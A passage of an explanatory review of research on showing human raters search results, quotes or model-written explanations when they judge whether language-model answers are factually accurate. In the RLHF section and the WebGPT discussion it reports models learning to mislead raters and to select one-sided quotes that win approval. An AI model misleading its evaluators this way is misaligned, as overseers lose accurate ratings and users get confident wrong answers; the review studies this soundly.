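# Giving raters retrieved evidence or model critiques when they judge factual accuracy

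## What raters judge, what they can be shown, and how the effect is measured

Companies that build large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, pay people called raters to judge whether the models' answers are correct. Depending on the job, a rater judges a whole response, or a single sentence or claim from it. Raters miss a lot of factual errors, so researchers have tried showing them aids alongside the response, such as search results, a source document, another model's explanation, or a list of supposed flaws. Experiments on these aids test whether raters who have one judge better than raters who don't.

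Most of the aids that researchers have tested ran on models from 2022 to 2024, so their error rates are out of date. The way people respond when an aid is right and when it is wrong may last longer, but measuring it takes more care than it seems.

### Where the ratings go

Some ratings are used for testing. A developer can have people label a sample of a model's answers to estimate how often it gets facts wrong. Researchers also use such labels to score automatic fact-checkers, ranking them by how often they agree with people.

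Other ratings go into training, usually through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Raters score or compare a model's responses. Developers then train a second model, the reward model, to predict those scores, because asking a person about every response would cost too much. They adjust the first model over many rounds until its responses earn high predicted scores. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, distinguish whether a response is correct, whether a hurried rater thinks it is, and what score the reward model predicts. Training acts on the predicted score. If raters habitually fail to penalize some kind of error, training does nothing to remove it, and if a writing style keeps raters from penalizing errors, training may well encourage that style.

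### Why unaided raters miss errors

Checking a date means leaving the page, finding a source and reading it. Noticing that a paragraph sounds knowledgeable takes no time at all.

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, measured how much tone affects judgments of factual accuracy. They had five language models write summaries, product descriptions and how-to answers under hidden instructions, including one to sound authoritative and persuasive and another to sound cautious and uncertain. Crowdworkers marked the responses that contained factual errors, and the three researchers labelled a subset themselves. Crowdworkers found errors in 2.2% of the assertive responses, while the researchers found them in 24.6% of those they labelled. The two figures were 4.3% and 20.3% with no instruction about tone, and 7.1% and 12.5% for cautious responses. On the generous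 assumption that every response the crowdworkers marked did contain an error, they caught about one in eleven of the assertive responses with errors and a little over half of the cautious ones. These ratios are rough because the researchers labelled far fewer responses than the crowdworkers did and concede that their own labels are not strictly unbiased.

Raters were instructed to look facts up on Wikipedia or Google. They earned 60 pence for each pair of responses, at a median of over £13 an hour, which implies they spent under three minutes checking two responses for seven kinds of error each. This suggests they looked up little. They were reading the responses, though, since in an earlier round of the same study they marked down a response that belonged to a different prompt more than 97% of the time. Other projects can't assume that their raters read the text. In *Real-World Summarization*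 (2025), where the texts were longer, only 24% of crowdworkers passed an attention check meant to be simple and visible.

Later work on tone suggests a similar effect. Park, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Critical or Compliant?*, showed 800 people a model's reasoning about a moral question paired with an image. Participants reported an error in 50.4% of the explanations with hedged wording, 47.0% of the neutral ones and 40.5% of the confident ones. The task was very different from fact-checking, and the averages seem to pool flawed explanations with sound ones, so some of the drop may be because participants were less willing to report errors, whether or not there were any.

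Length also makes errors easier to miss. Most datasets adopt the rule that one unsupported sentence makes a summary unfaithful. In *Averaging Bias*, Zhang, Feng and Zhou (2026) tested whether people apply that rule when they give a summary a single label. They had five AI models judge every sentence in four datasets, then compared each summary's human label with the judgment of its worst sentence and with the average across its sentences. In two datasets the human labels followed the average more closely, whichever model did the judging. Results in the other two were mixed. A reviewer then checked sentences that all five models had flagged in summaries that people had labeled faithful, and confirmed 24 of 27 as unsupported in one dataset but only 5 of 10 in another.

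To see what happens when training relies on ratings like these, Wen and colleagues trained models with RLHF on questions about a long passage and on programming problems, then hired people to judge the output from before and after training. Raters judging answers to the questions had three minutes and access to the passage, which was about 5,000 tokens long (a token is a word or part of one). Training barely changed how often the models were right, but raters approved their answers more often. The share of wrong answers to the questions that raters approved rose from 41.0% to 65.1% with one reward model and from 46.7% to 70.2% with another. For wrong programs, it rose from 29.6% to 47.9%.

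Chandna, Fluri and Carroll dispute that result in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, which reports what they consider major bugs in the code. In the question-answering task, the reward model scored answers without seeing the passage, so it could not tell a correct answer from a plausible one. The model in training saw only the opening of the passage, which they estimate was too short to answer the question in almost nine cases out of ten. When they fixed one of the three setups and switched to a newer base model, accuracy rose during training. They did not repeat the human evaluation. Wen and colleagues replied that cutting long inputs is common practice, and that a reward model without the passage represents a rater with no time to read it.

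So the human data still show that people approved about two thirds of one kind of wrong answer with the source in front of them. This experiment is now weak evidence on whether ordinary RLHF produces such answers. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) reports that satisfaction ratings and misleading language both rose after RLHF in a different setup.

### What a rater can be shown

Aids such as retrieved evidence and model critiques differ in how much of the judging they leave to the rater. Suppose a response says the Forth Bridge in Scotland opened in 1882, when in fact work on it began that year and it opened in 1890.

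| Aid | What the rater sees | What the rater still has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Search results | Titles, links and snippets for "Forth Bridge opening" | Pick a page, find the date, compare |
| Selected quotes | One sentence from a reference work, with the date 4 March 1890 | Compare, and trust that the quote is fair |
| Source document | A whole article about the bridge | Find the date, compare |
| Critique | "1882 is when construction began, not when the bridge opened." | Check whether the criticism holds |
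| Explanation | A paragraph of argument that the claim is false | Check the argument |
| Verdict with a confidence score | "Inaccurate, 92% confident" | Accept it or overrule it |

Evidence is text from outside the model, such as search results, quotes and source documents, shown without the model's conclusion. A critique is model-written text that points out a supposed flaw in a response. An explanation is model-written text that gives reasons for a conclusion about a claim, and a verdict is the aid's statement that the claim is accurate or inaccurate.

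The table runs from least to most directive, but the order among the kinds of evidence is loose. If the model that wrote the answer also picked the quote, the quote may influence a rater more than the full article would, because the model might have left out the sentence that contradicts the answer. Unlike an explanation, which can argue for either side, a critique can only push a rater towards flagging, so it is likely to raise the number of flags whether or not it is any good.

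Researchers can also choose which items people see. An AI model can rate the items first and attach a confidence to each judgment. People then review only the low-confidence set, the items for which the model's confidence is at or below a chosen threshold.

### Catching errors and condemning correct answers

Scoring a rater requires an answer that counts as correct, called the gold label. *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers* (2026) describes a careful way to make one. Three annotators label each claim and record the web address and passage they relied on, and a label supported by a passage overrides a label of "not enough information". As a check, two more people relabelled 50 claims, and all the label sets agreed on the factuality of 94% of them. But these two people worked from the passages already recorded, so their agreement is only weak evidence that the first annotators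 had found the right passage.

Gold labels make it possible to measure a rater's detection rate, which is the share of wrong responses the rater marks as wrong, and false-alarm rate, which is the share of correct responses marked as wrong. Papers use different terms for these outcomes. Wen and colleagues use "false positive" for a wrong answer that a rater approves, which is a missed error. In the terms used here, their question raters' detection rate fell from 59.0% to 34.9% with the first reward model.

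An invented example shows why one needs both rates. Of 100 responses, 20 are wrong.

| | Unaided raters | Aided raters |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong responses flagged, of 20 | 10 | 16 |
| Correct responses flagged, of 80 | 8 | 20 |
| Detection rate | 50% | 80% |
| False-alarm rate | 10% | 25% |
| Accuracy | 82% | 76% |

The aided raters catch six more errors than the unaided raters but mark twelve more correct responses as wrong, so their accuracy is lower. Accuracy is a poor guide when errors are rare. A rater who passed all 100 responses without reading them would score 80% and beat the aided group. Which group is more accurate also depends on how many responses are wrong. If each group kept the same rates of catching errors and rejecting correct responses, the aided raters would be more accurate whenever more than a third of the responses were wrong. If half were wrong, the unaided raters would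 score 70% and the aided raters 77.5%.

Did the aid help raters tell wrong from right, or did it only make them quicker to flag? Signal detection theory, which psychologists took over from radar engineering, gives a way to separate the two. Imagine that each response arouses some amount of suspicion in the rater. Wrong responses arouse more on average, but the two spreads overlap, and the rater flags whatever exceeds a personal threshold. The distance between the two averages, in standard deviations, is called d′ ("d-prime"), and it measures discrimination. If both spreads are bell curves of equal width, then

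d′ = z(detection rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

where z converts a proportion into the matching point on a standard bell curve, so that z(0.50) is 0. For the unaided raters d′ is 0 − (−1.28), or 1.28. For the aided raters it is 0.842 − (−0.674), or about 1.52. The threshold comes from the same two numbers:

c = −½ × [z(detection rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

A threshold of zero is neutral, and a positive one means raters are reluctant to flag. The threshold dropped from 0.64 to −0.08, so raters became much more willing to flag. Their discrimination also improved somewhat.

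Better discrimination accounts for about two of the six extra errors caught, and the lower threshold accounts for the other four. If the false-alarm rate had stayed at 10% while d′ rose to 1.52, raters would have caught about 12 errors instead of 10. Unaided raters, with a d′ of 1.28, could also have caught 16 errors by flagging more responses, but they would have wrongly flagged about 26 correct responses instead of 20. A developer who can tolerate false alarms, perhaps because a second person reviews every flag, may still prefer the aided raters.

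With 20 wrong and 80 correct responses, the standard error of each d′ is about a third, which is larger than the gain from 1.28 to 1.52. A real experiment would need far more judgments to support a gain of that size.

### When the aid is right and when it is wrong

An aid that delivers a conclusion divides the items into those it gets right and those it gets wrong. The accuracy of the people using it is then a weighted average:

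A = p·a_right + (1 − p)·a_wrong

Here p is the aid's own accuracy, a_right is the raters' accuracy on items where the aid is right, and a_wrong is their accuracy on items where it is wrong. Under-reliance means answering wrongly on items where the aid is right, so its rate is 1 − a_right. Over-reliance means doing worse than unaided raters on items where the aid is wrong. The comparison has to use the same items because claims that a model misjudges are often hard for people too, which may partly explain a low a_wrong.

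In another invented case, unaided raters get 70% of claims right, on easy and hard items alike. With an aid that is right 80% of the time, they score 90% where it is right and 40% where it is wrong, so A = 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.80. Overall accuracy rises by ten percentage points, but accuracy on the claims where the aid is wrong falls by thirty. Raters who copied every verdict would also reach 80%, with an a_right of 100% and an a_wrong of zero, so the overall figure doesn't show which happened.

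The formula also helps apply old experiments to newer aids. Suppose raters behave just as before, but a newer model supplies an aid that is right 95% of the time. The raters now score 87.5%, so the developer would get more accurate judgements by using the aid's verdicts alone. With these response rates, raters correct more wrong verdicts than they overturn right ones only when the aid is less than 80% accurate. Raters may change their behaviour once they notice that the aid has improved, and then a_right and a_wrong need measuring again.

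The split is harder to apply to plain evidence because a page of search results has no conclusion to be right or wrong. Researchers have to decide what counts as bad evidence, such as a passage that lacks the relevant fact.

Psychologists call the tendency behind that thirty-point loss automation bias. People favour suggestions from an automated system and discount contrary information, even when that information is correct. The classic settings are aircraft cockpits, intensive care units and nuclear power plants, where a person monitors a system that is usually right. People follow the system's bad advice and also overlook problems it didn't warn them about. Similarly, a rater may flag a correct sentence because a critique marked it as wrong, or pass a wrong sentence because the critique dealt with a different one. The opposite tendency, algorithm aversion, leads people to under-rely on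 a program by rejecting advice they would accept from a person.

### Agreement is a different thing from accuracy

Gold labels are expensive, so projects often report how well raters agree with one another and treat high agreement as a sign of quality. But an aid can raise agreement while lowering accuracy. Suppose five raters judge each claim independently, each with 70% accuracy. Any two of them agree on only 58% of claims. Their majority vote, the most common label among them, is right whenever at least three of them are, which is about 84% of the time. If all five instead copy an aid that is 70% accurate, they agree on every claim, but the accuracy of their majority vote falls to 70%.

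Voting improves accuracy when raters' errors are independent. But real raters who read the same confident prose or the same critique tend to make the same mistakes, so the 84% figure is optimistic even if they don't copy each other.

Even without evidence or critiques, raters can agree often and still miss most errors. Cecil and Freedman (2026), in *Beyond Majority Vote*, had medical professionals, students and AI researchers mark errors in chatbot answers to medical questions, section by section. Any two annotators agreed about 85% of the time, but individual annotators caught only about 20% of the errors that later reviewers confirmed. Agreement was high because most sections looked fine to everyone. Pairs of annotators agreed 10,859 times that a section had no error and 313 times that it had one. Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement that corrects for chance, was about 0.15, where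 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would give.

Majority voting would make these annotators' judgments less accurate. If five independent raters each have a 20% chance of catching a given error, at least three of them catch it about 6% of the time. Majority voting helps when the typical rater is more likely to be right than wrong about an item, which is not the case for subtle factual errors.

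The 20% needs qualifying because AI partly shaped the reference labels. The reviewers looked at sections where annotators disagreed or where GPT-5, an OpenAI model, had flagged something, and they read the annotators' and the model's comments before choosing a label. Cecil and Freedman acknowledge that a compelling but incorrect comment could have swayed them. Even so, the choice of reference can reverse a conclusion. GPT-5's flags were correct 2% of the time when judged only against labels on which all the first annotators had agreed, but 90% of the time when judged against labels that included the medical experts' review.

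## Raters who check answers against supplied sources: WebGPT, GopherCite and long summaries

When an answer comes with passages from its sources, a rater can compare the two instead of searching for evidence. Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) took this approach in *WebGPT*, a question-answering system built at OpenAI. They trained GPT-3, a large language model, to browse the web through a text-only interface, copy passages from the pages it visited, and write a paragraph-length answer. Raters saw the passages alongside the answer as references. Most of the questions came from Explain Like I'm Five (ELI5), a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations.

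### Judging a claim by its references

Raters compared two answers to the same question, each with its own references. In the full procedure, they rated how trustworthy the references were, marked each claim for relevance and support, and said which answer was more useful overall. A claim counted as supported if a reliable reference backed it or if it was common knowledge. But for most of the project, raters could skip everything except the final choice in nine out of ten comparisons, and the model was trained only on that choice. A comparison still took about ten minutes on average, while the crowdworkers in Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo's study spent under three.

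Nakano and colleagues didn't require raters to do their own research because they thought it would be difficult and subjective. They argue that checking an answer often takes expertise, even with a search engine, and they had found that raters struggled to spot subtle fabrications. It is also easier to write clear instructions for judging whether passages support a claim than for judging whether the claim is true, which they say makes raters agree more often.

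When comparing answers, their raters agreed with the researchers 74% of the time and with one another 73% of the time, counting a tie against a preference as half an agreement. Under that rule, people choosing at random would agree at least half the time, so 73% is less impressive than it sounds. Raters also weigh coherence and usefulness along with accuracy, so they can prefer different answers without disagreeing about any fact. All the raters had references, so neither rate measures how much the references helped.

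The drawback of this arrangement is that the model under evaluation picks the evidence. Nakano and colleagues worry that training on these ratings rewards a model for finding quotes that convince raters, whether or not the quotes fairly represent what is known. They saw early signs of this in WebGPT, which tended to accept whatever a question assumed. When asked whether dreaming of something and making a wish leads to success, it answered that a wish can come true "by the power of thought". Having raters score the trustworthiness of references may catch a bad website, but it doesn't address a one-sided selection of quotes from good ones.

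Nakano and colleagues expect this to get worse with more capable models and more contested questions. They suggest training models to find evidence for and against a claim, so that raters see both sides. They also warn that citations make answers look more authoritative, which could encourage automation bias.

### Plausible, supported and true

The following year, *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes* (Menick, Trebacz et al., 2022) described GopherCite, a DeepMind system that reduced the task to one answer and one quote from a page found by Google Search. The software forced the quote to match the page word for word, so raters didn't have to worry about invented quotes. They saw the answer, the quote and the page's title, but no link. The instructions told them to use nothing outside the app and to assume that Wikipedia is always correct.

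Raters judged separately whether each answer was plausible, meaning a reasonable, on-topic reply in a conversation, and whether it was supported, meaning that the quote was enough to convince them the whole answer was true. An answer could meet one criterion but not the other. When asked why strawberries have their seeds on the outside, GopherCite replied that they are the only fruit that does. Its quote supported this, but the answer was not plausible because it didn't explain why. When asked about the day the pubs ran dry in the poem "9-3", GopherCite gave an exact date, which was plausible but not supported because the lines it quoted contained no date.

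In its best configurations, GopherCite gave answers that were both plausible and supported for 80% of 115 short factual questions and 67% of 121 questions from ELI5, with margins of error of six or seven percentage points. The system is long out of date, so these scores matter less now than how raters used the quotes, which some baselines from the same experiment help show. Menick and colleagues took human-written reference answers to the factual questions and varied only the evidence that came with them.

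| Evidence shown with the reference answer | Rated plausible and supported |
|---|---|
| A paragraph that a person had chosen | 83.5% |
| The sentence with the closest word match | 51.3% |
| The first sentence of the Wikipedia article | 19.1% |
| A random sentence from the article | 3.5% |

The answers are the same in every row. Raters evidently read the quotes and didn't simply approve answers they recognized as right, which is reassuring. But anyone who treated these ratings as judgments of correctness would reject 16.5% of the reference answers when the evidence was good and 96.5% when it was random. A low score may just mean that a correct answer came with a badly chosen quote.

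Menick and colleagues also selected their raters for agreement. In the first round, 100 crowdworkers rated 20 comparisons that the researchers had already rated, and the researchers kept the 24 people who met an 85% agreement threshold. The pool eventually grew to 113 people and supplied all the training data and the ratings for the factual questions. High agreement within such a pool would be weak evidence that quotes help ordinary raters agree.

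Many of GopherCite's answers were plausible and supported but untrue on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that people often answer wrongly because of a common misconception. Menick and colleagues had raters judge the answers together with their quotes, as before. In a second test, raters judged the truth of the same answers without the quotes, using a list of trusted right and wrong answers. Raters found 59.3% of the answers plausible and supported, but only 22.4% truthful. Even if every truthful answer had also passed the first test, at least 37% or so of all the answers were plausible and supported but untrue, which is more than three fifths of those that passed.

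One of these answers shows that a claim can be supported by the text supplied with it and still be false. Asked what drinking Red Bull gives you, GopherCite replied "wings". Its quote came from a page about the drink and included the slogan "it gives you wings". Raters marked the answer as plausible and supported. The opposite claim, that drinking Red Bull doesn't make anyone grow wings, is true, but hardly anyone has written it down, so a search is unlikely to find a quote that supports it.

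Strictly speaking, the quote doesn't support "wings" either, because it is only evidence about a slogan. A careful rater could have rejected the answer on those grounds. The instructions also told raters not to mark an answer as supported if they happened to know it was false. Their comments suggest they knew this answer was false and approved it anyway. So loose judgments about support probably explain part of the gap between 59% and 22%, and clearer instructions might reduce that part.

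Clearer instructions won't help when the source itself is wrong or one-sided. Menick and colleagues describe an answer that cites one study when several others have failed to replicate it. A rater who sees only the quote can't know about the failed replications. Some true claims also have no short quote to support them. For example, showing that no US president was ever an AI researcher would require knowing every president's occupations.

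### Long documents and smaller units

When raters judge summaries, a claim that the source supports is usually correct, because a summary only has to report what its source contains. GopherCite also produced the false claim that firemen burn down houses containing controversial books, supported by a quote about the novel *Fahrenheit 451*. The same claim would be correct in a summary of the novel. But long sources make summaries hard to check, because a rater may have to search thousands of words to judge a single clause.

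Krishna, Bransom and colleagues (2023), in *LongEval*, surveyed 162 papers on long summaries and found that 73% included no human evaluation of them. Only 12 of the remaining 44 reported how well the raters agreed. The researchers then tested two ways of rating 120 summaries, each a little over 200 words long, of science fiction stories (about 5,200 words) and biomedical articles (about 3,100 words). In the first, raters scored the whole summary for faithfulness to its source. In the second, they judged whether each clause was faithful, and the summary's score was the share of clauses they accepted.

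Clause-by-clause scores varied much less between raters. On a 100-point scale, the average standard deviation among the three raters of a story summary fell from 18.5 to 6.8. For biomedical summaries it fell from 11.8 to 7.3, or from 11.7 to 9.3 when the researchers had stopped the summarizing models from copying long phrases. Both methods ranked the summarizing systems in the same order, but scoring by clause gave more precise estimates from the same number of summaries.

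The largest drop in spread may be partly due to a change of raters. For the stories, Krishna and colleagues took the whole-summary scores from an earlier project with its own raters, and hired different people to judge the clauses. Averaging also shrinks the spread, because disagreements about single clauses can cancel out. Suppose two raters each reject 4 of a summary's 20 clauses, with no clause rejected by both. Both give the summary a score of 80, so the spread is zero even though they disagree about 8 clauses. The experiment is good evidence that smaller units make scores steadier, but it had no gold labels, so it can't show that raters found more of the errors.

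Judging every clause is slow, so Krishna and colleagues looked at whether raters could judge fewer. If each rater had judged a random half of the clauses, the ranking of the summaries would have stayed roughly the same, with a rank correlation of 0.78 to 0.89 with the full ratings, where 1 is a perfect match. The spread between raters would have risen by 30% to 40%. Judging a random half works less well when a summary contains only one or two errors, because raters will often miss them.

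With smaller units, someone must also decide where one ends and the next begins. In *Dissecting Atomic Facts* (2025), annotators broke German administrative documents into single facts, and their agreement still varied widely after several revisions of detailed guidelines. Krishna and colleagues avoided this problem by splitting sentences at conjunctions and punctuation, so that all their raters judged the same pieces. Two projects that split text differently could still give the same summary different scores.

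### Highlighting the relevant passages

If searching a long document is the hard part, pointing raters to the right sentences should help. Krishna and colleagues tested this on human-written summaries of stories. They put errors such as a wrong name or an added negation into 50 clauses and left another 50 unchanged. Raters judged the clauses with no highlighting in the story, with passages a program had highlighted, or with passages the researchers had chosen by hand. The table gives agreement as Fleiss' kappa, which corrects for chance and is read on the same scale as Krippendorff's alpha.

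| Highlighting | Accuracy | Agreement | Median seconds per clause | Median seconds, first five clauses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93% | 0.71 | 41.4 | 115.6 |
| By a program | 92% | 0.64 | 48.2 | 84.6 |
| By the researchers | 92% | 0.63 | 40.4 | 60.4 |

Even the hand-picked passages didn't improve accuracy. They saved raters time on the first few clauses, but the advantage faded, apparently because raters were familiar with the story by then.

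The raters had little room to improve. Their 93% accuracy without highlighting, on 50 altered and 50 unaltered clauses, means about seven mistakes. Even if all of those were missed errors, the raters caught about 86% of the altered clauses. Wen and colleagues' question raters missed far more errors with the source in front of them, but they had only three minutes for a whole passage, while Krishna and colleagues' raters typically spent nearly two minutes on each of the first few clauses. The errors also differed, and a swapped name is probably easier to catch than a fluent mistake that a model has built the rest of its answer around. Highlighting might help more when raters are short of time or the errors are subtler, but this experiment didn't test that.

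Five raters who had judged real model summaries with highlighting answered a questionnaire. Four said the highlighting was useful only sometimes. It helped most when the summary was mostly correct and close to the source's wording, and least when a clause was unsupported. This makes sense because a highlight can lead a rater to the sentence that confirms a clause, but an invented detail has no matching sentence. The rater has to search the rest of the document before rejecting it, and nearly all the raters used keyword searches to do so. Krishna and colleagues recommend telling raters to read the whole source rather than rely on the highlights alone.

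### What a restricted source leaves out

Outside summarization, no source contains everything that is true, so the choice of source affects how many claims look wrong. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (Amatya, Setty and colleagues, 2026) measured this effect on biographies written by language models. An automatic checker split each biography into claims and looked for support in ten web search results per claim. The researchers then repeated the check with only the person's Wikipedia article. Wikipedia supported only two fifths of the claims that the web results supported, while the web results supported nearly every claim that Wikipedia did. Switching to Wikipedia lowered the share of supported claims by about twenty percentage points for models that wrote full-length biographies, and it also changed the ranking of the models.

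Human raters given only Wikipedia would face the same gaps. They could follow their instructions perfectly and still mark most of the other three fifths as unsupported. If the project counts unsupported claims as errors, many of those marks will be false alarms. Some of the marked claims may really be false, though, because some of the web pages may be wrong.

Two of the researchers also labelled 300 claims by hand, using only the evidence supplied. They agreed on 78% of their judgments about web evidence and 82% of those about Wikipedia, even though Wikipedia left out most of the supporting evidence. The two figures cover different sets of claims, so the difference may mean nothing, and it doesn't show that Wikipedia is the better source.

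Their labels also show that the checker's rejections were less reliable than its acceptances. Where the two people agreed about the web evidence, they confirmed 97% of the checker's acceptances but only 65% of its rejections. Recognizing support is easier than establishing that there is none, as the raters in *LongEval* also found.

A third label can separate claims that lack evidence from claims that the evidence contradicts. The two researchers could choose "cannot tell from evidence", although the agreement figures count that label as unsupported. *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers* keeps the labels separate. For each claim from a chatbot's answer, a model wrote a search query, and the researchers kept up to ten results from 1,397 approved web domains. Most of the domains belong to companies, and others to public bodies, universities and news organizations. The researchers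 left out two fact-checking sites because their articles might already give a verdict on the claim. Annotators read the pages in order and stopped when they could decide. This took about three minutes per claim, and three people's judgments of a claim cost about $7.50.

They had more than nine pages per claim on average, but couldn't settle 29% of the claims and refuted only 13%. Counting the undecided claims as wrong would raise the error rate from 13% to 42%. Some of them are surely false, so 13% is probably too low, but the pages aren't enough to tell by how much.

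The evaluation also has a rule for claims like the one about Red Bull and wings. If a claim denies that something happened and none of the pages mention it happening, annotators mark the claim as supported. One example is the claim that Japan's weather agency has not announced that extreme heat will begin in April 2024. The rule keeps true denials from being marked unsupported because no page states them, but it relies on the search finding any announcement that exists. The answers to 46% of the questions can change over time, so the researchers label each claim as of the day they collected the evidence, unless the claim specifies another time.

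Raters don't always follow the sources they are given. In *CAAFC* (2026), which describes an automated fact-checking system, three annotators chose the better of two pieces of evidence about a claim, then had to label the claim true or false using only that piece. Some gave labels that contradicted the evidence they had chosen. They may have misread it or relied on what they already believed. The instructions also gave them no way to say that the evidence was inconclusive.

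## Wikipedia passages compared with a ChatGPT explanation

A model can read the source passages for the rater and write a paragraph explaining whether the claim is true. This saves the rater a lot of reading, but the model's verdict may be wrong. In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, Si, Goyal and colleagues (2024) compared such explanations with the passages themselves.

Si and colleagues recruited 80 raters through Prolific, a website for paid online studies, and put 16 in each of five groups. Every rater judged 20 claims, half true. The claims came from FoolMeTwice, a dataset that crowdworkers built by reading Wikipedia and writing claims to fool other crowdworkers. Si and colleagues sampled 200 claims that took at least two sentences of Wikipedia to check. One true claim was that a single spacecraft has visited Neptune and that the planet has more than 13 moons.

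One group saw only the claims. A second also saw the ten Wikipedia paragraphs that a search program ranked as most relevant, with the first one open and the others available by clicking. A third instead saw a short explanation by GPT-3.5, the model behind ChatGPT at the time. A fourth saw ChatGPT's arguments for both sides, and a fifth saw both the Wikipedia paragraphs and the explanation. The instructions discouraged raters from searching the web, and there was no time limit.

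ChatGPT wrote its explanations from the same ten paragraphs, and 78% of the explanations had the right verdict, compared with 59.5% when it answered from memory. So the experiment mostly compares reading the evidence with reading a model's account of it.

Raters with no aid judged 59% of the claims correctly. Those with Wikipedia passages scored 73% and those with ChatGPT explanations 74%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Raters took 2.53 minutes per claim with passages and 1.01 with explanations. Explanations therefore look like the better aid for speed, but raters who used them scored below the 78% they would have reached by copying every ChatGPT verdict.

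### When ChatGPT was wrong

Si and colleagues also split the claims by whether ChatGPT's verdict was right.

| What raters saw | Accuracy where ChatGPT was right | Accuracy where ChatGPT was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Claim only | 61% | 49% |
| Ten passages | 79% | 54% |
| ChatGPT's explanation | 87% | 35% |

Unaided raters also did worse on the claims ChatGPT got wrong, so those claims were probably harder. But raters who read the wrong explanations relied on them too much and scored 14 points below the unaided group. Raters with passages didn't show the same drop, although at 54% they were close to guessing.

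Splitting accuracy by whether ChatGPT was right gives 0.78 × 0.87 + 0.22 × 0.35, or about 76%, close to the 74% that Si and colleagues report. In every 100 claims, raters overruled about 8 of ChatGPT's 22 wrong verdicts and about 10 of its 78 right ones, so they were slightly less accurate than if they had accepted every verdict.

Raters spent about as long on wrong explanations as on right ones, which suggests they didn't notice anything that made them slow down. Many wrote that the explanation looked convincing, especially when it quoted the passages, or that they knew nothing about the topic and trusted ChatGPT.

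Each rater saw only about four claims with a wrong explanation, so these figures come from about 70 judgments per group. Raters also differed widely from one another. Given that spread, the 14-point gap between explanations and no aid is about 1.7 standard errors, and the 19-point gap between explanations and passages is about 2.2. The experiment is decent evidence that raters do worse with a wrong explanation than with passages, but weaker evidence that they do worse than with no aid.

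### How often an explanation has to be right

Si and colleagues don't calculate how accurate explanations must be to beat passages, but one can work it out from their figures. If a share p of the explanations is right, the expected accuracy of each group is

explanations: 0.87p + 0.35(1 − p)

passages: 0.79p + 0.54(1 − p)

Raters were 8 points more accurate with explanations than with passages when the explanation was right, and 19 points less accurate when it was wrong. If p is the share of explanations that are right, the two aids break even when 0.08p = 0.19(1 − p), which gives p = 0.19/0.27, or about 70%. ChatGPT's explanations were right 78% of the time, only a little above that, which is why the two groups nearly tied. If 60% had been right, raters would have been about 3 points more accurate with passages, while at 95% they would have been nearly 7 points more accurate with explanations.

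This calculation assumes that all four conditional accuracies stay fixed as p changes, but they may not. If a better model explained the same 200 claims, raters with passages would see the same evidence and still score 73%, so explanations would need to be right about 73% of the time to match them. The better model's remaining mistakes might also be harder to spot. That would lower raters' 35% accuracy when the explanation is wrong, and explanations would then need to be right even more often.

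Sampling error matters even more. If the true gain from correct explanations were 4 points instead of 8, the break-even point would be 83%. The calculation explains the near tie in this experiment, but the 70% break-even point is too uncertain to use as a rule for choosing an aid.

### How raters caught bad explanations

When raters saw only an explanation and correctly overruled it, their most common reason, given in 41% of cases, was that the explanation contradicted itself. For example, ChatGPT rejected the true claim that the American judge Charles Evans Hughes died in Massachusetts and was buried in New York, then wrote that he had died in Osterville, Massachusetts, and was buried in a cemetery in the Bronx. A rater noticed that the explanation supported the claim.

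Self-contradiction is a clumsy mistake that newer models probably make less often. If so, raters who see only an explanation will lose their most useful warning sign. Raters who also had the passages relied on self-contradiction in only 16% of such cases and on the passages in 64%.

When raters rejected a correct explanation, they were most often relying on their own knowledge or a guess. One believed a false claim about a music room at Alcatraz because of a half-remembered tour of the prison. Among the 16 raters who saw explanations, those who took longer also tended to be less accurate, with a correlation of −0.54. With so few people, this could be due to chance, but it is consistent with the fact that accepting every verdict would have been more accurate than the average rater.

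Some of ChatGPT's errors came from gaps in the search results. The ten passages contained every sentence needed to check the claim in 81.5% of cases, and at least one such sentence in 93%. ChatGPT's explanations were right 80.4% of the time when the evidence was complete and 67.6% when it wasn't. Human accuracy also fell when evidence was missing, sometimes sharply for raters who had the passages.

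Still, missing evidence explains only a minority of the errors. The percentages work out to 44 wrong explanations among the 200 claims, and in 32 of those cases ChatGPT had all the evidence. A rater with the passages could have caught those 32 mistakes, but without them could only have gone by whether the explanation looked odd.

Raters' confidence also gave little warning of their errors. Si and colleagues converted it to a scale from 0 to 1, and raters with an aid averaged above 0.6 even on claims they got wrong. Only unaided raters stayed unsure. Raters who had passages were more confident than those who had only explanations, whether their judgments were right or wrong.

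### The same comparison with more raters

A larger experiment found a similar pattern in a different task. Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *To Believe or Not To Believe*, had 162 Prolific workers check answers that an AI system had supposedly extracted from three popular science articles, such as where a study took place and what it found. Each worker judged 15 answers, about 30% of which were wrong. A third of the workers had the whole article, a third had three passages that a search program had picked, and a third had a model's explanation.

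| | Whole article | Three passages | Explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 85.7% | 83.1% | 80.8% |
| Share of answers accepted | 71.5% | 64.7% | 86.5% |
| Detection rate | 74% | 81% | 40% |
| False-alarm rate | 9% | 16% | 2% |
| Seconds per correct judgment | 45.8 | 33.0 | 25.4 |

Accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups. Raters with explanations caught only half as many errors as those with passages, but they hardly ever marked a correct answer wrong. The detection and false-alarm rates are calculated from the accuracy and acceptance figures, assuming that exactly 30% of the answers were wrong.

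These rates give a d′ between 1.8 and 2.0 in all three groups, so raters could tell right answers from wrong ones about equally well. The groups differed mainly in how willing raters were to flag an answer. The threshold c was about 0.1 with passages and 1.2 with explanations.

Irons and colleagues partly built this result into the experiment, because they prompted the model to justify every answer, including the wrong ones. Some of its explanations contained objections anyway, and the researchers left those in. They told raters that a different AI would check the answer and explain whether it was correct, so raters had reason to expect impartiality. Si and colleagues had asked ChatGPT whether each claim was true, which is closer to what a developer would do. The newer experiment is therefore better evidence of how easily a one-sided explanation persuades people than of how well they would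 judge accuracy with an ordinary automated fact-checker.

### ChatGPT's verdicts on news headlines

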